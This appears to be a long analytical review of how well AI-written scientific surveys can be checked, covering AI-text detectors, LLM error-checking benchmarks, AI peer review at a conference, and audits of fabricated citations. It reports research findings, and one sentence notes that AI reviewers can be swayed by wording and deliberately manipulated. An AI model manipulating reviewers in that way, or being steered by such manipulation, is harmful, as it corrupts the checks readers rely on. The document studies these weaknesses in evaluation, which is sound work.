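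All seven are research tools, which Sadeghian and colleagues ran without training them on peer reviews. Commercial products may do better. Some of the human reviews date from 2023 and 2024, when reviewers may already have been using AI, so a few apparent false alarms could be correct detections. Surveys are longer than reviews and follow different conventions, so these rates may not apply to them.

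Lin and colleagues suggest looking for several signs of AI authorship in surveys. The most obvious are leftover chatbot phrases such as "as an AI language model" or "my knowledge cutoff", which they found in several preprints. They also look for reference lists that overlap heavily with those of other surveys, repetitive wording, consecutive paragraphs that all begin with "Furthermore", and authors who post more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators.

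A leftover chatbot phrase is strong evidence that a chatbot produced at least part of the text, but anyone who proofreads the survey can delete it. The other signs are weaker. Two surveys of a narrow topic should share many references, and an author may publish many surveys without a chatbot's help. Lin and colleagues treat leftover phrases as clear evidence, but overlapping reference lists only as a reason to look closer. They found less varied vocabulary in suspected AI surveys than in ones known to be by people, whereas in the peer reviews the AI texts had the more varied vocabulary. Differences in length and type of text could explain this, but a sign that changes direction between kinds of document is hard to use. The survey comparison is also uncertain because Lin and colleagues only suspected that the first group was AI-written.

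### Why authorship cannot stand in for accuracy

Even a perfect detector of authorship would not find a survey's errors. The sentence about gradient descent is true with the word "convex" and false without it, but a detector that looks at style will give both versions of the survey almost the same score because they differ by only one word. The detector also gives a single score for a whole passage, which does not show which of several hundred claims to doubt.

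Machine-written text is often correct. In the test with hidden claims, the students' final verdicts supported most of the unaltered AI-written claims. A reader who rejected all machine-written text would reject those claims, along with Sonnet's headache summaries, in which specialists found no more errors than in their colleagues' summaries.

Human authors also make serious mistakes. The stem-cell paper with 39 discrepancies appeared before language models could have written it. A detector that correctly identified it as human-written would have falsely reassured readers.

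Mixed authorship makes the label even less useful. When a researcher writes a survey and has a model polish it, a detector may flag the text although every claim and every error came from the researcher. The reverse is more dangerous, because someone can restate claims from an AI-written survey in their own words and keep an invented result in text whose style is human.

The peer reviews give some indication of how much content a model keeps when it changes a text's style. Reviews that a model had reworked scored 0.92 against their human originals on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, while two human reviews of the same paper scored 0.83 against each other. The measure is too coarse to show whether individual errors remain, but a model that keeps the substance of a text will probably keep many of its mistakes.

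### Using authorship to direct checking

A reader with little time could reply that knowing who wrote a survey can be useful even if it doesn't identify errors. If machine-written surveys contain more errors on average, it makes sense to check them first. How much this helps depends on how much the error rates differ and how accurate the detector is.

Suppose an editor receives 50 surveys written by people and 50 written by machines, each with 100 claims, and that 5 per cent of the claims in the human surveys and 10 per cent in the machine-written ones are false. In a test on unmixed reviews, Fast-DetectGPT caught about 90 per cent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the others. A detector with those rates would flag 45 of the machine-written surveys and 5 of the human ones.

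In the flagged surveys, 9.5 per cent of the claims are false, compared with 7.5 per cent in the whole pile. An editor who checks flagged surveys first will therefore find about a quarter more false claims for the same number checked. But the surveys that passed contain 275 of the 750 false claims, so an editor who skips them will miss 37 per cent of the errors. If human and machine-written surveys have the same error rate, the detector doesn't help the editor find false claims.

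Authorship can also suggest what to check first. When GPT-4o answered research questions without a search tool, most of the papers it cited did not exist, so a reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a text can sensibly check its references first. A survey by a person may need a different order of checks.

Someone who has asked an AI system for a survey already knows who wrote it, so none of this helps them. They need another way to choose which claims to check, such as by how much a decision depends on each one.

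For texts from elsewhere, it would be simpler for authors to disclose their use of AI, and this might also improve how people read. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, participants who did not know the source often looked for clues to authorship in their comments, such as tone, pronouns and odd grammar, while those who knew it wrote more about missing numbers and whether the evidence supported the results. This contrast is only suggestive, because a language model sorted the comments into themes and a researcher checked a sample. Nobody measured whether the informed readers would have found more errors.

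## Automated checkers tested on scientific papers

Language models can check a survey for errors, which detectors of machine-written text cannot do. Researchers have tested language-model checkers mainly on ordinary research papers, so the results apply only partly to surveys.

### How a model searches a paper

In the simplest kind of automated check, the user gives a model the whole paper and asks for a review or a list of mistakes. The wording of the request matters. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper's numbers and claims raised the share of planted errors the models found from 12.1 to 22.2 per cent. The study tested only two models, both dated by 2026.

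More elaborate systems divide the review into smaller tasks. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab. It checks each passage of a paper against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, so it can detect when a symbol's meaning has changed from several sections earlier. At the end it merges duplicate comments.

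Other systems also use tools. The AI reviewer in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper in five stages, can run code and search the web, and then criticizes its own draft review. Skepthical, built by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, opens the cited papers, recalculates numbers with code and checks equations with algebra software.

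To score a checker, researchers have to match its objections with the known errors. In *FLAWS*, a model returns up to ten passages that it thinks contain an error. A passage counts as a find if another model judges that it matches the planted error, or if the wording is close enough:

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed)/(words in the longer text)

A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match. Suppose a checker quotes the last 14 words of the 17-word gradient descent sentence that lacks "convex". Its similarity to the full sentence is 1 − 3/17, or 0.82, so the checker gets credit even if it flagged the sentence for the wrong reason. Nguyen and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires the comment to quote the altered text and a model to judge that the comment's explanation identifies the error introduced by the change.

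Automated matching seems accurate enough to compare systems. In 253 cases from *FLAWS* on which two human annotators agreed, the program credited 62 of 63 real finds and wrongly credited 6 of 190 misses. Zubeldia and colleagues had models from three companies vote, and they were unanimous 93.5 per cent of the time. But models can agree on a wrong verdict, and a person checked the verdicts for only one paper.

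### Results on planted errors

The table gives the highest recall reported in each of several tests, except in the first row, which averages two models.

| Test | Size | System | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 145 errors | Two open-weight models, told to verify | 22.2 |
| *FLAWS* | 713 errors | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1 |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 errors | Five-stage reviewer | 63.9 |
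| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 errors | Skepthical | 70.6 |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 errors | GPT-5.5 | 71.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers | OpenAIReview on GPT-5.5 | 71.6 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 errors | GPT-5.5, long instructions | 81.1 |

Newer models score higher, but the tests also differ in difficulty. If a model could find an error it had planted, *FLAWS* discarded that error. Its filters for validity and difficulty kept only 39 per cent of the errors planted by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 per cent of those planted by GPT-5. Each of the 713 papers in the final test contains one of the remaining errors, so GPT-5's recall of 39.1 per cent understates the share of ordinary planted errors it would find. With only one guess per paper, it found 9 per cent.

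GPT-5 also found 31 per cent of the surviving errors that it had planted itself, although another run of the same model had missed them all. The final test's looser matching rule explains some of this difference, but a model can also find an error on one attempt and miss it on the next. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors planted in Litvak, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting necessary information.

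Nguyen and colleagues compared whole systems on the same papers, which came from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8 per cent of the planted errors with a single request and 71.6 per cent inside OpenAIReview. The commercial service Reviewer3 found 26.5 per cent. Another open-source system, coarse, found at most 20.7 per cent, but the team ran it only with cheaper models. Reviewer3 and coarse each return just five to ten comments per paper, which limits how many errors they can find.

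OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5, found 85 per cent of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83 per cent of false claims, but only 47 per cent of small changes to formulas and numbers. On these small changes, it did hardly better than a single request to GPT-5.5. A running summary helps when the evidence is spread across a paper, but not when the error is within one equation.

A checker's instructions can matter as much as its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. Its recall on the astrophysics papers was 28.8 per cent with the short request and 61.0 per cent with the detailed instructions. The model and tools were the same, but with the short request the agent read the paper and replied without running any code. GPT-5.5 depended less on the instructions.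 Its recall rose by less than one percentage point in astrophysics and by 17 points in machine learning with the detailed version. A non-expert who just asks for a review may therefore get much worse checking than the best scores suggest.

A system can also find an error and then leave it out of its review. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports this among the failures of a system that found 27 per cent of 115 planted reasoning errors. In the test by Biswas and colleagues, the stage that checks a paper's significance caught 53 per cent of the errors concerning significance, but only 45 per cent appeared in the final review.

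### When one false objection spoils a review

A checker can raise its recall by objecting to more sentences, and most of the tests above don't penalize false objections. *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, shows how much such a penalty can change the result.

For *SciReview*, experts wrote research passages in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, then planted a few conceptual errors in each and explained why they were wrong. A model has to work through the reasoning in the text to find these errors, because *SciReview* leaves out mistakes that could be found by looking up a fact. The team also sorted the errors by difficulty, based on how leading models performed.

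The three models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, finding 62 per cent of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10 per cent when a single false objection disqualified the whole run. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45 per cent under the same rule, and experts rated its reviews highest overall. No model found every error in more than one passage.

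The fall from 62 to 10 per cent does not require many false objections. If a run's recall is unrelated to whether it contains one, the strict score is the ordinary recall multiplied by the share of runs with no false objection. For GPT-5.4 that share is 10/62, or 16 per cent. If false objections occur at random, with an average of m per run, a share e^(−m) of runs has none:

e^(−m) = 10/62, so m ≈ 1.8

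Fewer than two false objections per run would therefore be enough. Gemini's ordinary recall was at most 62 per cent, so at least 45/62, or 73 per cent, of its runs were clean. This implies at most 0.3 false objections per run.

The strict rule is too harsh for an expert, who can dismiss one bad objection and use the rest. It makes more sense for a non-expert, who may "correct" a true sentence because of a false objection. But the rule treats a run with one false objection and a run with twenty as equally bad, so it exaggerates the difference between a slightly careless checker and a careful one. It also depends on the experts' passages having no unplanned errors, because a valid objection to one would disqualify a run too.

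Zubeldia and colleagues measured false objections on 15 unaltered papers in each field. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the machine-learning papers, and the automated judges marked 12 of them (9 per cent) as false. If no two of these were in the same review, they would disqualify 12 of the 15 reviews under the strict rule. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections, 9 of them (13 per cent) false. A test should report both the number and the share of false objections, since here the number fell while the share rose.

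Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the judges found 30 per cent of them false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning, compared with 3 per cent of general objections. These rates may be too low, because the team did not count ambiguous objections as false. Skepthical had one of the lowest rates (2.8 per cent in astrophysics), but the team used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge every system's mathematical objections, including Skepthical's own.

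People who use OpenAIReview complain about false objections too. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 27,587 comments from a public version of the system. Users gave the comments 407 likes and 283 dislikes. A model sorted the disliked comments by probable reason, classing 109 as false positives, 49 as trivial and 63 as correct points that the author had rejected. Users voted on only 2.5 per cent of comments, so these numbers do not measure the system's precision.

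### Errors that authors made themselves

Most collections of real errors are small because someone has to confirm each error. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) lists a collection of 262 errors in 242 papers. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) assembled another, SPOT, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It contains 91 errors from 83 papers, all of which led to corrections or retractions and were acknowledged by the papers' authors.

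The best of ten models tested on SPOT, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, found 21.1 per cent of the errors with a precision of 6.1 per cent, which gives a baseline for measuring progress. Over four attempts, it found 63 per cent of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which are less relevant to a written survey.

These figures imply that o3 raised about 315 objections, nearly four per paper. Son and colleagues counted each objection as false unless it matched one of the 91 known errors, so the low precision partly reflects the scoring. Their case studies suggested that the papers had few other real errors, and experts found that the models misunderstood material in ways typical of students. But an unmatched objection could still be right, so 6.1 per cent is a lower bound.

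In the later test by Bianchi and colleagues, a checker using GPT-5 raised objections to published AI papers, and a second run of the model removed those that looked false. People confirmed 83 per cent of the remaining objections. The newer model probably explains part of the gap between 6 and 83 per cent, but the two tests use such different definitions of a false objection that the gap does not measure progress.

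Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but the human checkers considered 86 potentially substantive, for instance because they could change how a reader interprets a result. The human checkers were the study's own authors, who had built the automated checker, so independent verification would be stronger evidence. When the team ran the automated checker on 2,500 published papers, it raised at least one objection to 99 per cent of them and an average of 4.7 per paper.

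In one case, a paper stated that a dataset contained 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The checker caught the error without a search tool, so it must have learned the correct size during training. A model can sometimes catch factual errors without opening the source, but a reader can't tell in advance which ones.

### Scientists rate individual criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports one of the largest human assessments of AI criticisms. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models, which could also read supplementary files and code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant and well supported.

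| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Correct, significant and well supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |

The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant. The study limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. The limit may have helped the models, because a reviewer limited to five points has reason to leave out typos.

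The scientists also had to say which AI reviewers matched the human ones, so they probably knew which criticisms came from AI. Pairs of scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were incorrect, so small differences in the first column mean little.

The study includes an automated benchmark, in which a model judges new reviews by the same three criteria. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision of twelve models (94 per cent) and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of the lowest (60 per cent), the reverse of their order in *SciReview* under the strict rule. GPT-5.4's precision did not fall when it could make up to fifteen criticisms instead of five, so the limit does not explain the reversal. A checker's precision may instead depend on the task, since a model can point out that a paper omits a detail with little risk of being wrong, but must get the science right to find a conceptual error.

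### AI reviews at a large conference

AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews. Biswas and colleagues report that the system produced the AI reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 questionnaires, about a third of them on AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But they thought AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had raised points a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent that it had missed points a person would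 probably have caught. Fourteen per cent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

The survey recorded the impressions of people who chose to respond. It did not check whether the criticisms were right. The planted-error test gives firmer evidence that the system's design helped. The full system found 63.9 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.9 per cent for a single request. It still missed more than a third of them, and the test did not measure false objections.

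### Combining several models

Different models find partly different errors, so pooling their objections raises recall. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six models. The best found 71.6 per cent of the planted errors, and all six together found 83.3 per cent. In Litvak's test, pooling all the systems raised recall from 71 to 93 per cent.

The gains are much smaller than they would be if the models' misses were independent. Multiplying the share of errors that each of the six models missed gives

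0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007

If the six models had missed errors independently of one another, together they would have missed fewer than 1 per cent. They missed 16.7 per cent, so some errors are evidently hard for all of them. Comparing the errors two models found would therefore underestimate how many remain, as it does with two readers who have the same training.

The 45-scientist study found a similar overlap. It paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point in 21 per cent of AI pairs and about 3 per cent of human pairs, so an AI panel is less varied than a human panel of the same size. The three AI models together raised 46 per cent of the points that human reviewers made.

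Running the same model several times sometimes finds more errors. In tests by Son and colleagues, four runs of o3 raised the share of errors found from 18 to 38 per cent, but Litvak found no additional errors by running newer models three times. The newer models may be more consistent, or the errors they missed may have been too hard for them to detect.

Pooling also makes the list of objections longer. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, to find 93 planted errors. Many comments must be duplicates, and some probably identify real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. Keeping only the objections that two models share would shorten the list, but it would also discard the errors that only one model found, which are what make pooling worthwhile.

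### From research papers to surveys

A survey depends on its sources much more than an ordinary research paper does. SPOT and *FLAWS* contain only errors that a checker can find in the paper itself, so a good score on either is little evidence that a checker can catch errors about sources. The test by Zubeldia and colleagues is more relevant, because a quarter of the planted errors misrepresent a cited paper, for example by reversing its conclusion. The table shows recall for Skepthical and for whichever other system did best on each type of error.

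| Type of error | Astrophysics: Skepthical | Astrophysics: best other | Machine learning: Skepthical | Machine learning: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Numbers | 80.0 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Mathematics | 73.8 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 91.1 |
| General | 82.2 | 72.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Citation errors were the hardest type for the best systems in both fields. In astrophysics, Skepthical did much better on them than the others, probably because it always opens the cited papers. Claude Code could also have downloaded papers from arXiv but never did. In machine learning, opening the sources gave no clear advantage. The models seem to have learned that literature better, and general knowledge could expose more of the planted errors there, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper. A survey on an obscure or very recent topic is more like the astrophysics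 case, so its checker needs to read the sources.

Clumsy planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. Suppose 34 per cent of a test's errors read awkwardly in context, as in the audit by Teo and colleagues, and a checker finds 70 per cent of all the errors, including every awkward one. Its recall on the others would be (70 − 34)/(100 − 34), or 55 per cent. Awkward wording could therefore inflate the result considerably, but it would not explain all of it. *SciReview* reduces this problem by having experts write the errors. Wording alone can also sway AI reviewers' scores, and Teo and colleagues confirmed that these systems can still be deliberately manipulated.

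A non-expert given a list of objections still has to decide which are right. In the 45-scientist study, the experts' comments on the AI reviews suggest that some false objections are much easier to dismiss than others. In 37 of 260 comments on weaknesses, the expert pointed out that something the AI review listed as missing was in the paper. One AI review faulted a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction in lines 489 to 496. A patient lay reader might find that passage by searching the paper.

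Another 100 comments concerned criticisms that ignored the norms of the field or demanded too much. For example, an AI reviewer objected that a particle physics paper from CERN lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps such material internal and does not normally expect authors to share it. A lay reader could not learn this from the paper, and the objection sounds reasonable.

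Accepting every objection is risky even when the checker is good. Bianchi and colleagues' checker had a precision of 83 per cent and suggested a correct fix for 75.8 per cent of the real mistakes it found. Of 100 objections, about 63 would identify a real mistake and fix it correctly, 20 would identify a real mistake but offer a wrong fix or none, and 17 would be about text that was already right. These proportions could be worse for a survey, because many objections would concern what a source states, which the checker could not look up.

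## Checking citations and sources, in tools and in published work

The best checkers of research papers did worst on citation errors, and a survey usually has many more citations than an ordinary paper. Researchers have built separate tests for citations and run them on AI-written reports and on millions of published papers.

### Four questions about a citation

Checking a citation can involve checking whether the cited work exists, whether the reference gives its details correctly, whether the work is relevant to the claim, and whether it supports the claim. A citation can pass the first three checks and fail the last. In the gradient descent example, the sentence without "convex" could cite a real handbook on the topic, with the right authors and year. A reader would find the error only by comparing the sentence with the theorem.

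Anyone with a search engine can usually check whether a cited work exists and has the stated authors, and the abstract is often enough to judge whether it is relevant. To judge whether the work supports the claim, a reader has to find the right passage and recognise which qualifiers matter.

Researchers also use different criteria to distinguish an invented work from a real work cited with wrong details. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* checked the references in six literature reviews by GPT-4o. It accepted a reference as genuine if a real publication closely matched its title and authors, even if the volume, pages or identifier were wrong. Treating a wrong identifier as proof of fabrication would produce a higher fabrication rate for the same reviews.

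### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links in reports and answers from ten AI systems. Their program requested each page and, if that failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They took an archived copy as evidence that the page had once existed, and classed dead links with no archived copy as invented.

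Between 5 and 18 per cent of each system's links were dead, and between 3 and 13 per cent were invented. Google's deep research tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 113 links per question and had the highest share of invented ones. OpenAI's tool averaged 41, of which 3.5 per cent were invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative, but the archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" links may once have worked.

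This problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let three models run the same test on their own links and replace the failures, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because websites block automated visitors. A smaller model also ran the test but kept proposing links that had already failed.

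Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus. He found that these tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Their remaining faults are small errors in the reference details and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

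A reader without such a tool can compare citations from several models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that, among 69,557 citations from ten models, accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 per cent when at least three models gave the same citation. This filter needs no specialist knowledge, but it probably favours famous papers and discards real ones that only one model cites.

### Working links with weak support

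*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. A program paired each sentence in a model's report with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the stated facts. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of citations that passed each check.

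| Model | Link works (%) | Relevant (%) | Supports the sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Almost any of these reports will therefore reassure a reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic, even though between 23 and 61 per cent of the citations failed the support check.

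Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a true sentence fails if the cited page does not mention the fact. Their method probably also understates how well the sources support the text. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may have based on something else. It also judges each source separately, so a sentence that combines findings from two papers and cites both can fail twice, even if the papers together support it. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but does not report how often it agreed with people. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because each model probably answered only about 30 questions. The team lists 130, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth.

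As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, although over 92 per cent of links still worked and were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models become overloaded with information. The scoring method may explain part of the fall, because a report based on more sources is likely to have more sentences that combine several of them.

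### Tracing mistakes to an agent

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences through three open-source systems to find the agent responsible.

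Their procedure starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. A language model searches the material the orchestrator received for passages that back the sentence. If there are none, the orchestrator invented it. If there are some, the model checks whether those passages had citations and whether the orchestrator kept the citations. If the orchestrator passes these tests, the procedure repeats them on the agent that supplied the passage. On 50 test sentences, the automated verdicts on a single agent's work matched those of human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

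In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, 84.7 per cent of the errors arose at the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of all errors were fabrications, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations or statements based on uncited notes. Many unsupported sentences may therefore be true but missing their source. A non-expert who deletes every unsupported sentence would delete these true ones too.

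However, the procedure works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so a citation mistake by the orchestrator can hide an earlier invention. This probably happens often in AI-Q, because 71 per cent of the sentences sampled from its researchers' notes contained a mistake, usually an invention. The true share of inventions could therefore be well above 31 per cent.

TrajectoryKit, the weakest of the three systems, ran on a small model throughout. Fabrications made up 95 per cent of its errors. Typically, its orchestrator attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source. Only 7 per cent of its sentences that needed a citation had adequate support, compared with 59 per cent for AI-Q.

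Agents made mistakes in 1 to 15 per cent of sentences when they summarised one document at a time, but AI-Q's searchers made mistakes in 62 per cent of sentences when they summarised all the results of a search together. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from single documents instead of the researchers' notes. The share of adequately supported sentences rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The gains are promising but uncertain, because the test covered only 50 questions and each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points.

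### The audit of 50 surveys

In November 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the result of a January audit, which had reported that 17.0 per cent of citations in 50 recent surveys about language models and generative AI led to no existing work. Its author had interpreted the figure as a stable level of decay in the literature and blamed AI models that find correct titles but invent identifiers. The withdrawal came after a reader asked how the figure fitted the audit's own breakdown of the failures. The November paper explains what went wrong and audits the same surveys again.

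The first program read the references from PDF files, and text extracted from a PDF often loses its spaces. Many references contain a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program treated the DOI and the following text as one identifier, failed to find it and recorded the reference as invented. Of 154 citations with supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text of this kind and 33 had identifiers that were cut short. The program also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. It recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys, and those 16 contain a third of the references.

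The January paper's claim of a flat trend over 16 months was also wrong because authors had submitted the surveys within four and a half months.

For the new audit, İlter took the reference lists from the surveys' source files. A program looked up each reference in the DOI system, arXiv and two large bibliographic databases, and recorded failed lookups separately from works it could not find. İlter then reviewed the 326 doubtful references with an AI assistant's help. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 (0.14 per cent) were fabricated.

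İlter also traced the 939 citations that the January audit had counted as leading nowhere:

| What the citation turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work, found automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, a non-scholarly source or a reference that could not be checked | 42 |
| A doubtful reference that was not fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no matching reference in the authors' files | 208 |

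The 939 included none of the 13 fabricated references, so the first program had zero precision and zero recall as a detector of fabricated references. Nine of the 13 were in surveys from which it had extracted nothing, and it missed the other four as well.

When fabrication is this rare, even a much better program would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it finds all 13 fabricated references and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 8,999. It would raise about 90 false alarms, so only 13 of its 103 flags, or 13 per cent, would be correct. An audit that reported every flag as a fabrication would overstate the rate about eightfold.

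The new figure has weaknesses too. Nobody independently checked İlter's verdicts. The margin of error, from 0.08 to 0.25 per cent, assumes the references are independent, although 11 of the 13 fabrications are in two surveys. The program accepted 8,645 references because their titles matched and did not compare authors, so it would have missed invented authors on a real title. The audit also doesn't show how often AI-written surveys contain fabricated references, because the 50 surveys are about AI and nobody established how much of their text AI wrote.

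### References made from real parts

Nine of the 13 fabricated references combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. İlter calls these chimeric references. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, under its correct arXiv identifier, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A reader who follows the identifier finds a paper on the right subject and may conclude that the reference is real.

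Another cites a method called REPE for understanding requests in several languages. REPE exists, but the reference gives the wrong authors, title and conference. Its DOI has the correct format for the conference named, so the error shows only when someone compares it with the real paper's DOI.

Chimeric references are hard for software to catch because their titles are often close to real ones. The first automatic pass of the new audit classed 49 references as likely fabrications, but only 5 of them were (a precision of 10 per cent). It put the other 8 fabrications among the partial title matches. Comparing authors helped little, since only 4 of the 67 references with a familiar title but different authors were fabricated. In some cases, the search could not find the real paper from the altered title, so there were no authors to compare. İlter found most of the fabrications by reading the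 entries.

A non-expert can check a reference, because it only involves opening the cited work and comparing its title, authors and venue with those listed. But the 50 surveys averaged 186 references each, and few readers will check them all.

A language model could have recombined the details in these references, but so could an author writing from memory or a faulty reference manager. İlter considers ordinary mistakes less likely in the two worst surveys, because the same invented co-authors appear in more than one reference and some authors have generic names such as "Smith, George".

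### Counting fabricated references in millions of papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter published in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

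The team avoided the main fault of the January survey audit. They took the references from structured files (HealthDay, 2026), which label each part of a reference, so a program doesn't have to guess where an identifier ends. They also filtered the flagged references and searched for them in four databases, including Google Scholar. They estimated a precision of 91 per cent, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real works.

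The audit did not estimate recall, as Practical Neurology notes, and it may be low. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the main index of medical papers gives each entry, and excluded the other 23 per cent. A nonexistent paper has no such number, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. A chimeric reference with the right number and a slightly altered title could also have passed the title comparison.

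Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method to audit 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They did not try to decide which individual references were fabricated. Some references fail to match any database for ordinary reasons, such as a misprinted title, and this already happened before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

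For August 2025, this gave 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in the medical archive PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law.

The subtraction removes mistakes like those in the January survey audit as long as they stay equally common. Zhao and colleagues' first search left 4.9 per cent of all references unmatched, and most of these were non-academic sources, badly extracted titles or works missing from the databases. But if authors now cite more blog posts or very recent preprints than they did in 2022, and some of these get past the filters, the method will count the resulting increase in unmatched references as fabrication.

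The two large audits give very different rates of fabricated references in PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so about 0.013 per cent of references were fabricated, a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate. The missing identifiers could explain much of the gap, and changing citation habits could explain some of it. The true rate probably lies between the two. Both audits found a steep rise from 2024, which a constant measurement error would not produce. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they mention careless use of AI, commercial paper mills and deliberate misconduct.

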